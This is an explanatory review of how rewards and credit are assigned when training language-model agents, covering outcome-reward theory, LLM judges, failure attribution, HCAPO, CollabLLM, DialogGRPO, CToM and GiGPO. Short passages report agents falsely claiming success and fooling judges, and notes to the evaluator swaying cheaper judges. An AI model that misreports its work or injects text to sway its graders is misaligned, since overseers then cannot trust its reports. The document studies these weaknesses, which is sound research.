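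The hard case is a simple chain with two actions at each step and deterministic state changes. A rough calculation shows where H⁴ comes from. The label can be a random number between 0 and H whose average is the true total, such as H for a success and 0 for a failure. Its standard deviation is then on the order of H, so with n trajectories, the estimate of each step's contribution is off by about H/√n. Over H steps, the possible loss is about H²/√n, which falls to ε when n is H⁴/ε². With a separate reward for each step, the noise at each step would be at most about 1, and the same calculation would give H²/ε². The single factor of H is the difference between the worst cases of the two settings, and the difference on a particular task can be larger, as it is here.

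This relatively mild result depends on step rewards that add up to the total. Ren and Xie also study tasks that succeed only if every step is right, like entering a password. Suppose the password has 20 binary digits and the log contains random attempts. Each correct digit appears in half of them, so C_sa is only 2, but almost every attempt scores 0. Their bound implies that getting the expected loss below 1/8 takes at least 2¹⁸, or 262,144, trajectories, and the number doubles with each extra digit. If every digit were correctly labeled as right or wrong, one attempt would reveal the password.

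Adding "no mistakes so far" to the state and giving a reward only at the end turns the password task into a sum. But random attempts almost never reach the last step without a mistake, so C_sa becomes exponentially large instead. Outcome rewards for language-model agents have the same structure. With the full history as the state, any final score is a sum of step rewards, most of them zero, and the difficulty becomes one of coverage. Ren and Xie do find rules other than a plain sum for which the number of samples needed stays polynomial, provided that different step rewards lead to noticeably different outcomes.

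Offline results also do not apply directly to methods such as GRPO, which collect new attempts during training. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show that total rewards are nearly as good as step rewards online if a single distribution of states and actions could cover every policy under consideration. When that condition fails, the gap can be large even for short trajectories. They construct two-step tasks with d features that can be learned from about d²/ε² attempts with step rewards but require a number exponential in d with total rewards. They also show that fitting a reward function first and exploring afterward can fail completely, because the agent may settle into behaviour that never produces the data needed to correct the fit.

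### The critical horizon

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how far back from the outcome a learner can still tell a good step from a bad one. Suppose an agent is on either the right track or the wrong one, and each later step switches tracks with probability 0.05. Starting on the right track makes finishing there more likely, but each later step reduces that advantage by 10%, so only 12% of it remains after 20 steps. The number of trajectories needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting the remaining advantage therefore takes about 68 times as many trajectories as detecting the full difference between the tracks at the end.

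Emadi's general bound for judging step t is

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²),

where Δ² measures how different the good and bad versions are immediately after the step, η is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step, and ε is the allowed error of the test. In the example, η is 0.81. The distance at which n trajectories stop being enough is roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η), which Emadi calls the critical horizon. With a million trajectories and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 but only 32 for η = 0.7. Checking the work partway through restarts the decay, but keeping the required number of trajectories polynomial takes a number of checks that grows almost in proportion to length.

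Emadi explains the contrast with Jia and colleagues by saying that coverage worsens exponentially in long processes where any step can fail. This is true of the password task but not of every process the bound covers. In the example with two tracks, both tracks appear regularly in the log at every step, so coverage stays good at any length if the log also includes every action.

Two other differences, in the data and the goals, explain more. Emadi's test uses only final results, while Jia and colleagues' learner also uses the recorded states in between. Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was good, while Jia and colleagues want a policy with a high average reward. As the signal from a step fades, the step's effect on success also shrinks. At the limit of 110 steps in Emadi's example, the step changes the success rate by at most 0.05 percentage points, so misjudging it matters little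 unless many such effects add up.

However, that effect is small only under the policy that produced the log. In the password task, getting the first digit right raises a random agent's chance of success from zero to one in 524,288. Once the agent knows the other 19 digits, its success depends entirely on the first. The value of the clarifying question in the earlier example depends on the agent's other actions in the same way.

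It is unclear where the critical horizon lies for real agents. Emadi's predictions about signal decay matched simulations in which η was known. The experiments with language models tested other parts of the theory, and estimating η from data remains future work.

### Advantages and Q-functions as step rewards

Developers can also create step rewards by rerunning an agent from points along a trajectory and recording how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage function of any fixed policy as the step reward does not change which policy is best, but using a Q-function may.

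In the counterexample, an agent first goes left or right and then makes a good or a bad choice. The policy used for the estimates goes left and always makes the bad choice, so it earns 0. It would earn 1/2 if it went right. The table shows each quantity summed over the two steps.

| Trajectory | True reward | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
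| Left, bad | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, good | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, bad | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent trained to maximize the sum of Q goes right and earns 2/3, although it could earn 1 by going left. Summing Q counts the same reward twice, once at the first step as an expectation and again when the agent earns it. The advantage subtracts what the agent could already expect, so each step adds only the change in expected reward. On average, a policy's advantages sum to its own reward minus the reward of the policy used for the estimates. That second reward is the same for every candidate policy, so ranking candidates by their summed advantages gives the same order as ranking them by reward.

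This is compatible with the earlier result that Q can replace the return in a policy gradient. There, each action's Q value multiplies the update for that action, and the values are not summed over the trajectory. The error comes from treating Q as a reward and maximizing its sum over the trajectory.

Advantages can also mislead an agent that looks only one step ahead. In the example, going right has an advantage of 1/2 and going left has 0, but the best trajectory starts by going left. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, in general, training on step rewards is safe only if every action with the highest cumulative step reward also leads to the best achievable outcome. If two actions tie for the highest, the agent may pick the one with the worse outcome.

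## Judging a finished trajectory: did it succeed, and which step decided it?

Every training scheme described so far starts from a score for the finished attempt. An answer key or a software test can supply that score for some tasks, but for others a person or a model has to read the record of the attempt and decide whether the agent succeeded. They can also try to identify which step decided the result, and training can use that judgment to give some actions more credit than others.

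### What makes a whole record hard to grade

Steps that each look fine can fail together. A travel assistant might book a cheap flight that lands at midnight and a pleasant hotel whose desk closes at ten, leaving the traveller with nowhere to sleep. A bad step may do no harm if the agent notices and repairs it later. And a good result may have little to do with the steps before it, since the assistant that ignores a user's reply still succeeds three times in ten.

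*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a failure in which the mistake came three steps before the wrong answer. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so at step 19 the system answered that the two lists shared five films instead of six. A grader can explain the wrong answer only by checking step 16 against the table from step 12. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) argues that the records of computer-use agents are especially hard to judge, partly because these agents can take hundreds of steps, each depending on the steps before it.

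### Did the agent succeed?

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models judge whether an agent succeeded. They collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four language models. The 351 tasks included shopping, posting on forums and updating business records. Six experts read the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it risked side effects and whether it got stuck repeating itself. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

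Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 model judges and of the rule-based checks that come with the tasks. Their main measure was precision, the share of reported successes that are real, and no model judge reached 70%. The rules were more precise but missed nearly half of the real successes. For example, one rule accepted only the exact name of a national park and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

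Such errors can reverse a comparison between agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common websites, the experts judged that the GPT-4o agent succeeded 42.3% of the time and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. Under the rules, the success rates were 25.6% and 29.5%.

Several of the model judges' mistakes came from trusting the agent's account of its own work. One agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge agreed. Another put the right cereal in the shopping cart without buying it, and the judge credited it with a purchase. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to claim success without completing the task.

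*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models on 292 of the trajectories. The table shows these results beside the older ones, but the comparison is rough because the sample and the prompts differ.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks, 2025 | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, the most precise model judge in 2025 | 69.8% | 83.1% |
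| GPT-5.6 with reasoning, 2026 | 81.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | 89.3% | 54.3% |

The newer judges are more precise but stricter. At these rates, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 56 trajectories, of which 50 were real successes, and rejected 42 other real successes. If a developer only wants good examples for fine-tuning, a missed success just means less data. Under GRPO, a missed success does more harm because it gets a reward of 0, and training pushes the agent away from the actions it took.

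Side effects remain hard to judge. The general-purpose models scored between 27% and 34% on a measure that combines precision and recall, but only 19 trajectories had side effects, so these figures are uncertain. The same models scored at least 84% at detecting repetitive loops.

Subramanian also used pairs of ordinary chat answers to test whether text aimed at the judge could sway it. A note to the evaluator, added to the worse answer, reversed at most 2.3% of the GPT-5.6 and Claude judges' correct verdicts, but between 16.7% and 49.0% of those from nine cheaper models that return verdicts without writing any text. A developer has reason to test a cheap judge for this weakness before training an agent against it.

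### Which step decided the result?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 records of failures by 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. At best, models identified the agent with 53.5% accuracy and the exact step with 14.2%, and accuracy fell as the records grew longer.

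Scores have since risen a good deal. In June, *FALAT* (2026) reported finding the exact step in 46.0% of the automatically generated records and 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones, which are longer. Deng and colleagues reported higher scores in October. The table shows their results on all 184 records with the model GLM-5.2, for three simple ways of asking and for their own method, DeFA.

| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
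|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Check one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Repeatedly pick the half with the error | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

With DeFA, the model maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. For each candidate step, it judges whether a correct alternative was available and would have made the attempt succeed. The model's answer is still a guess, though a developer could check it by rerunning the agent from the chosen step.

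A stronger model does not seem to be enough without a method of this kind. GLM-5.2, when given the whole record at once, finds the exact step only slightly more often than the best 2025 methods did. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also finds that step accuracy does not consistently rise with model size or capability.

However, the simple methods often pick a step close to the error. Reading the whole record locates the error to within three steps almost as often as DeFA does. That may be good enough for a developer looking for a bug. But in training, a penalty that is one step off falls on a different action, which may have been correct.

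Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step in 289 records, and they disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. An expert who expects the agents to search the web first will blame a different step from one who is happy for them to start by writing code. The paper concludes that models score badly on Who&When mainly because it allows only one right answer. DeFA's gains on the same labels suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

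*Who&When Pro* avoids the disagreement by creating its own failures. It replays the beginning of a successful attempt, injects an error and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases in which the error turns success into failure. The dataset has 12,326 failed trajectories. On a sample of 300 text trajectories, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time with DeFA and 69.7% of the time by reading the whole record at once. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent trajectories because it considers attribution on them nearly saturated.

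Such high scores are a reason for distrust, because a classifier can reach them without checking a step against the rest of the record. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that takes only the words of one step at a time. It found the injected error in all 311 trajectories of a text-game agent and in 95.2% of those of another system. In the text-game records, the agent's written reasoning almost always stops right after the error, so the last step with any reasoning is nearly always the one with the error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 were right only 56% to 59% of the time on these records. Models fine-tuned on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. These models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, so if a developer used one to assign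 credit, it would often penalize the wrong action in records without that clue.

Xu and Gao also tested a benchmark that mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own. A similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Good results on injected errors may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find the failures a developer needs to diagnose.

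### Turning hindsight into credit

Hindsight credit assignment, an idea from 2019, compares how often an agent takes an action in general with how often it took that action in attempts that turned out well. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the comparison gives the action's value exactly:

Q(s, a) = [ h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) ] × V(s).

Here h is the probability that the agent took action a in situation s, given that the attempt succeeded. In the example with p = q = 0.5, the assistant asks a question in 50% of all attempts but in 60% of the successful ones. Dividing 60% by 50% gives a ratio of 1.2, and multiplying that by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.6, the value of asking. Guessing has a ratio of 0.8 and a value of 0.4.

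The practical difficulty, as *GraphHCA* (2026) notes, is estimating h, for which the original method trains an extra model. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own model instead. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. After a successful attempt, the algorithm shows the model the situation before each action again, this time with the successful final state in the prompt.
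2. The model writes nothing new. The algorithm reads off the probabilities that the model now gives to the tokens of the action it took, and averages them into a score.
3. The algorithm divides this score by the average score of all the actions in the attempt and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. This is the hindsight ratio, ρ.
4. It multiplies ρ by the attempt's reward R, which it first shrinks by 5% for each remaining step. The result is the action's hindsight value, Q_H.
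5. It standardizes these values within the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage:

A = (R − μ)/σ + ω × (Q_H − μ_H)/σ_H.

The μs and σs are group means and standard deviations, and the weight ω is normally 1. In successful attempts, the algorithm replaces a negative hindsight term with zero, so hindsight can only add credit.

Suppose the model gives the tokens of two actions a typical probability of 0.9 and those of a third action 0.3. HCAPO compresses these differences, giving scores of about 0.98, 0.98 and 0.79. It then divides each score by the mean of the three, which gives ratios of 1.07, 1.07 and 0.86.

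In the third step, HCAPO divides by the average for the whole attempt, whereas the theory divides by the probability of the same action before the outcome was known. An obvious action, such as opening the only door in a room, can therefore get a high ratio even though knowing the outcome made it no more likely.

HCAPO also does little to explain failures. A failed attempt normally earns 0, so all its actions have a hindsight value of 0, whatever their ratios. Although the method can divide credit among the actions in a successful attempt, it can't identify the step that caused a failure, which is the task in Who&When.

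Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO succeeded 91.4% of the time on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, compared with 77.6% when trained with GRPO. On WebShop, the success rates were 73.8% and 66.1%. The extra scoring took about 8.3% of the training time. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO results from an earlier paper that used the same settings. In that paper, GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same point, reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs.

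In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising ω from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1 lifted success on ALFWorld from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0%. The added term clearly helps, but it contains both the hindsight ratio and the 5% discount, which favours short attempts. The test varies both together, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from hindsight. Agents trained with HCAPO needed about 5.8 steps on WebShop, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, and either part could explain the difference.

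The hindsight scores also tend to undervalue preparatory actions. On ALFWorld, the model easily identified the final cleaning action as useful but sometimes gave low scores to earlier ones, such as walking to the right place or opening a container. Tan and colleagues averaged each action's value with that of the next action, which passes some credit backward. This raised the success rate from 91.4% to 96.9% for the larger model but only from 87.0% to 87.2% for the smaller one.

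### Luck and contribution

Knowing that an attempt succeeded doesn't show whether an action contributed or the agent was lucky. Suppose an agent opens one of two envelopes, each with an independent even chance of holding a prize, and wins. If the final state shows which envelope it opened, a model given that state will raise the probability of that choice from one half to nearly 1. The choice then looks important, although the other envelope was just as good. The full theory corrects for this by averaging over all attempts, including wins with the other envelope, where this choice has a ratio of 0. HCAPO lacks this correction because it scores only the action the agent took.

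Reading more carefully can't always solve the problem, as the earlier hidden coin toss shows. Zhang therefore treats judges' verdicts and probability ratios as stand-ins for causal credit until someone calibrates them against real continuations or interventions.

But a judge can be wrong about many actions and still speed up learning. In the earlier example of 20 independent choices, where only the first matters, the signal took 19 trajectories to match the noise. Suppose a judge multiplies the update for each choice by 1.2 if it rates the choice important and by 0.8 otherwise. A perfect judge reduces the 19 trajectories to about 8, and a judge that is right about each choice 80% of the time reduces them to about 12. A judge that guesses at random raises the number only to about 20.

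Some practical evidence supports this too. Zhang and colleagues found that models' attributions on Who&When were more useful in aggregate than case by case. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past attempts into reusable instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the unmodified system. The diagnoses changed the agent's instructions rather than the model, so the result does not show that they would work as rewards.

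The calculation with 20 choices assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to what the agent chose and how the attempt ended. Such mistakes average out over many attempts, but a consistent bias does not. If a judge regularly scores clarifying questions too low, or marks an attempt as successful whenever the agent reports success, more training reinforces the error. HCAPO limits the effect of this bias by taking success from the environment's own check and by keeping the full GRPO advantage. It can't remove the bias entirely, because an action that never earns the hindsight bonus is still reinforced less than alternatives that do.

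## Valuing a message by the conversation that follows: CollabLLM

HCAPO works back from a known result to find the actions that led to it. For assistants that work with people over several turns, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates what would follow a message before setting its reward.

CollabLLM aims to correct the bias toward guessing in rewards that grade one reply at a time. In one example, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, but the code also converts the text to lowercase and deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks about the user's preferences. A model that judged helpfulness rated the code higher. A check of the solution gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the next two or three turns of the conversation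 were simulated and included in the scoring, the question scored much higher.

### The multiturn-aware reward

CollabLLM calculates the reward for a message in four steps:

1. It fixes the conversation so far, s, and a candidate message, a.
2. A language model that plays the user and knows the user's goal, g, replies to the message. The assistant responds, and the two continue for up to w further turns.
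3. A scoring rule grades the whole conversation, including the simulated part, f.
4. The algorithm repeats the simulation and averages the scores.

In symbols, the multiturn-aware reward is

MR(s, a) = average of R*(s, a, f | g), over simulated continuations f,

and the score for a conversation is

R* = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

The task score compares the last solution in the conversation with a reference, for example by running tests on the code. The second term is a penalty for the text the user has to read and write. The third is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engaged with the user. Wu and colleagues set w to 2 and ran three simulations per message.

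The reward estimates Q(s, a) over only the next w turns. Zhang and colleagues looked only one exchange ahead when they trained models to ask clarifying questions. The longer window suits tasks such as writing a document, where one reply from the user rarely settles everything.

In the ask-or-guess example, suppose the conversation ends once the assistant answers, taking 200 tokens if it guesses and 300 if it asks. Let λ be 0.0005, the value CollabLLM uses for coding and mathematics. Leaving interactivity aside, a guess is worth 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.30. Asking is worth 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 if the assistant uses half of the replies it gets, but 0.36 − 0.15 = 0.21 if it uses one in ten. With the length penalty, the assistant has to use one reply in four for asking to match guessing, up from one in six without it.

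The interactivity rating can undo this. If the judge rates the conversation with a question just 0.2 higher, asking scores 0.35 and guessing 0.30, even for an assistant that ignores every reply. Training would then make the assistant ask more often, which would lower its success rate.

Three simulations also give a rough estimate. If asking succeeds 60% of the time and guessing 40%, three independent runs of each would favor guessing 18% of the time and tie 28% of the time. Training has to average out these errors over many conversations.

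### Results in simulation and with people

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to help a simulated user with three tasks: writing a document resembling one of 100 published articles, solving one of 600 coding problems, and solving one of 200 hard mathematics problems. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that encourages it to ask questions, and a version trained with direct preference optimization on fresh simulations.

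| Task | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, overlap with the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The relative gains over the prompted model average 18.5%, but the absolute gains are small, with a difference of about eight problems in mathematics. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but this is weaker evidence because training rewarded interactivity.

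A separate test on the document task gives the best evidence for looking ahead. It compared rewards simulated over windows of one, two and three turns with rewards based only on the immediate reply. One of these immediate rewards combined the same task, length and interactivity scores without simulation. The simulated rewards led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity. Longer windows generally improved the results, but Wu and colleagues chose two turns to balance this improvement against the amount of simulation needed.

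Training on coding also made the model ask for clarification more often on a new task, answering questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also asked unnecessarily on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

In the user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The prompted model took longer than either, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions. A participant also complained about having to repeat information to CollabLLM. These results show that people preferred the trained assistant, but they don't show that the look-ahead was responsible, because the study didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards.

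### How far to trust a simulated user

A message's estimated value depends on how the simulated user responds to it. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as a simulated customer, compared with 15.3% for real people. Another simulator, UserLM-8b, gave almost twice as many names, order numbers and similar identifiers per turn as people did. Such errors can make the reward for asking a question too low if the simulated user volunteers details, or too high if it answers every question clearly.

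In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was an ordinary chat model instructed to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

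The first assistant had learned to do well mainly with users like the simulated one it trained with. The two assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing user, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With a simulated user that neither had trained with, the first scored 73.0 and the second 82.8. Making the role-playing model larger did not significantly improve the assistant, but making the fine-tuned model larger did.

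This result is hard to reconcile with CollabLLM's success in its own user study. The two studies used assistants of different sizes and scored them differently. Suh and colleagues gave each whole conversation the average of two model judges' scores, while CollabLLM scored single messages, partly against reference solutions. Reference solutions may make a poor simulator less harmful. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between their two assistants on coding and mathematics requests, which usually have a correct answer. The largest differences were in creative writing, role play and editing.

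More realistic role-playing can help. Suh and colleagues got better assistants by starting from real opening messages and adding personas, although the fine-tuned simulated user still produced better ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can effectively and cheaply replace people in evaluating assistants. Evaluation is an easier use of a simulator than training, because training gives the assistant many chances to find and exploit the simulator's quirks.

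*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) extends learning from simulated users by training them to grade each of the assistant's turns as well as reply. These grades would provide step rewards without the need to simulate the rest of the conversation, but a clarifying question would receive the reward it deserves only if the simulated user could foresee its value.

### Whose future, and at what cost

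The estimate also depends on which model plays the assistant in the simulated turns. For its pre-generated training data, CollabLLM used GPT-4o, which is much stronger than the model being trained. Suppose GPT-4o would use the user's reply nine times in ten and the smaller model one time in ten. Asking is then worth 0.84 to GPT-4o and 0.36 to the smaller model. The smaller model would do better to guess, but training on the data would still teach it to ask. The harm may be limited, because the data also include later turns in which GPT-4o uses the replies, and the smaller model can learn from those.

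CollabLLM's online versions avoid the mismatch by having the model in training continue its own conversations. Adding this stage after training on the pre-generated data raised the coding pass rate from 12.3% to 13.0% and mathematics accuracy from 15.5% to 16.5%. Because the stage also added more training, the gain can't be attributed to better estimates alone.

These simulations take a lot of compute. With a window of two turns and three simulations, evaluating one candidate message requires generating up to 12 further messages, half from the user model and half from the assistant, and scoring three conversations. The pre-generated document data contain 500 conversations with 2,303 turns. With only two candidates per turn, running every simulation to the end of its window would require generating about 55,000 messages. Rerunning an agent that uses tools also requires restoring its environment,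 which is mostly unnecessary for a text conversation.

### Information now, answers later: DialogGRPO

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, run the simulation before training. They took 4,930 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant, listed the goals and details in each, and removed some of these items to make vague versions of the requests. A simulated user reveals a missing item only when the assistant asks about it.

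Their method, DialogGRPO, first builds a map of possible conversations for each training request. Each point on the map is the set of items known so far. A strong model, GLM-5.1, proposes several questions at each point, and the simulated user's answers determine where they lead. Different orders of questions that uncover the same items meet at the same point, which saves repeated work. Each useful question then earns

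R = Q + α × min(number of new items, cap).

Q is the look-ahead value, the average score of several paths that follow the question. Each path is scored by how well its final answer would cover the user's needs, minus a penalty for each turn. The second term rewards the information the question uncovers immediately. The algorithm compares the questions at each point with one another, as GRPO compares attempts, and trains the model to favour the better ones. It doesn't need a simulated user while it updates the model.

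Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in response to only 2.0% of the vaguest requests. After training, it did so for 91.2%. Its coverage score, which also penalizes unsupported assumptions, rose from 0.38 to 0.67 out of 1. It asked questions in response to 5.2% of complete requests, whereas a prompt encouraging questions raised that figure to 42.8%. Fine-tuning on the best paths from the map had already raised coverage to 0.63, so most of the gain came from good examples, and comparing individual questions added the last 0.04.

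On the vaguest requests, removing the look-ahead term lowered coverage from 0.67 to 0.60, while removing the immediate reward lowered it only to 0.66. The immediate reward mattered more on requests that hid the user's purpose but kept the details, where it raised coverage from 0.60 to 0.64 and the number of items recovered per turn from 0.68 to 0.76. The combined reward counts each item twice, once when the user reveals it and again in the final coverage, which encourages the model to gather several items with one question.

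Zhang and colleagues also tested CollabLLM on the vaguest requests. It asked questions on 4.4% of them, compared with 82.0% for a DialogGRPO model of the same size, and its coverage was 0.37, compared with 0.49 for DialogGRPO. The comparison favours DialogGRPO because it had trained on requests of this kind, while CollabLLM had trained on documents, code and mathematics. Still, the result shows that learning to ask in one setting may not carry over to another.

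DialogGRPO has a similar mismatch over who continues the conversation. The model that proposes the questions can see the missing items, so the look-ahead may assume better follow-up questions than the trained model can ask. The simulated user also always cooperates, so Zhang and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound.

### Anticipating the user's reply: CToM

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), the assistant itself learns to look ahead. The method, CToM, lets it ask a question, draft a response or submit its last draft as final. After writing a draft, the assistant predicts the user's reply. If fixed word-based rules classify that predicted reply as dissatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, before the user sees anything.

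During training, a simulated user replies to every draft, including the discarded ones, and the assistant learns to predict those replies. This prediction training runs alongside GRPO, which gives the whole conversation one reward for task success, minus a small penalty for the user's effort. CToM adds a much denser learning signal, capped at half the strength of the GRPO update, without dividing the reward among messages.

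The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The middle row shows results for CToM's prompts and revision loop with the same reward but without the prediction training.

| Training | Mathematics, solved | Coding, tests passed | Writing, overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.1% | 48.9% | 17.9 |
| CToM without prediction training | 77.8% | 47.0% | 18.0 |
| CToM | 79.6% | 51.1% | 19.1 |

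The standard errors on coding are about 3 points, so the lead there is uncertain. Compared with the middle row, CToM also needed 8% fewer user replies on coding and 17% fewer on writing.

The writing results resemble the trap in the ask-or-guess example. Both the untrained model and the model trained with ordinary GRPO finished every document in one turn, so the GRPO model never got a reply to learn from. CToM's prompts led to conversations of more than five turns, but without prediction training the documents were hardly better. The assistant also had to learn how to use the replies it got.

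How often CToM asks questions depends on the task. Questions made up 32.7% of its actions on writing, 2.9% on coding and none on mathematics, where the problem is already fully stated. When Zeng and colleagues added a bonus for varying the choice of action, the assistant asked more questions and its scores fell on all three tasks, from 79.6% to 72.6% on mathematics. The bonus encouraged variety whether or not a question was useful, so this is evidence only against indiscriminate questions.

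CToM relies on its simulated user even more than CollabLLM does, because it learns to reproduce that user's replies and revises its drafts to suit them. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested it with people.

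## Comparing actions taken from the same point: GiGPO and ProVer

Simulating several continuations, as CollabLLM does, takes even more computation when the agent uses tools. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which avoids these extra simulations by reusing the attempts that GRPO already makes. Across several attempts at the same task, the agent often reaches the same situation but takes different actions. GiGPO compares what happened after each action.

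### How GiGPO compares actions

GiGPO adds a second comparison to GRPO:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task from the same starting point, and each attempt gets an advantage, A_E, as in GRPO.
2. The algorithm looks for states that occur more than once, whether in different attempts or within one. A state here is what the environment currently shows, such as a page of search results.
3. For each action from a repeated state, it adds up the later rewards, shrinking each by 5% per step of delay: R = r₀ + 0.95 r₁ + 0.95² r₂ + …
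4. It subtracts the average of these returns over all visits to that state. One version also divides by their standard deviation. The result is the step advantage, A_S.
5. It trains the action on A = A_E + ω × A_S, with the weight ω set to 1.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the idea with two shopping attempts that reach the same results page. In one, the agent opens the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the other, the agent moves to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, the agent buys the first item right after opening it, and the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation.

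| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.85 |
| Open the second item | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 | −1.10 |

GRPO would give both items +0.5. GiGPO ranks the right item above the wrong one, but only by 0.09, and it still makes the wrong one more likely because the agent recovered in that attempt. The difference comes entirely from the discount, since both items would otherwise have a return of 1.

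The comparison helps more when many attempts go wrong early. Suppose six of eight attempts never find the right product. The other two find it, but one then picks the wrong size and fails. Under GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the mean reward is 1/8, so choosing the wrong size gets only −0.125, the same as every action in the other failed attempts. Among the two attempts that reached the product page, the mean is 1/2. Ignoring the discount, GiGPO adds −0.5 for choosing the wrong size, for a total of −0.625.

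The step advantage estimates Q(s, a) − V(s). The average over visits to a state estimates V, but the estimate of Q comes from the single continuation that followed the action, so it also reflects chance events in that continuation. Without the discount and the division, the step advantage would be the attempt's final reward minus a baseline for that state.

### Results on household tasks and shopping

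The table shows success rates from Feng and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5 models, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, not dividing | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

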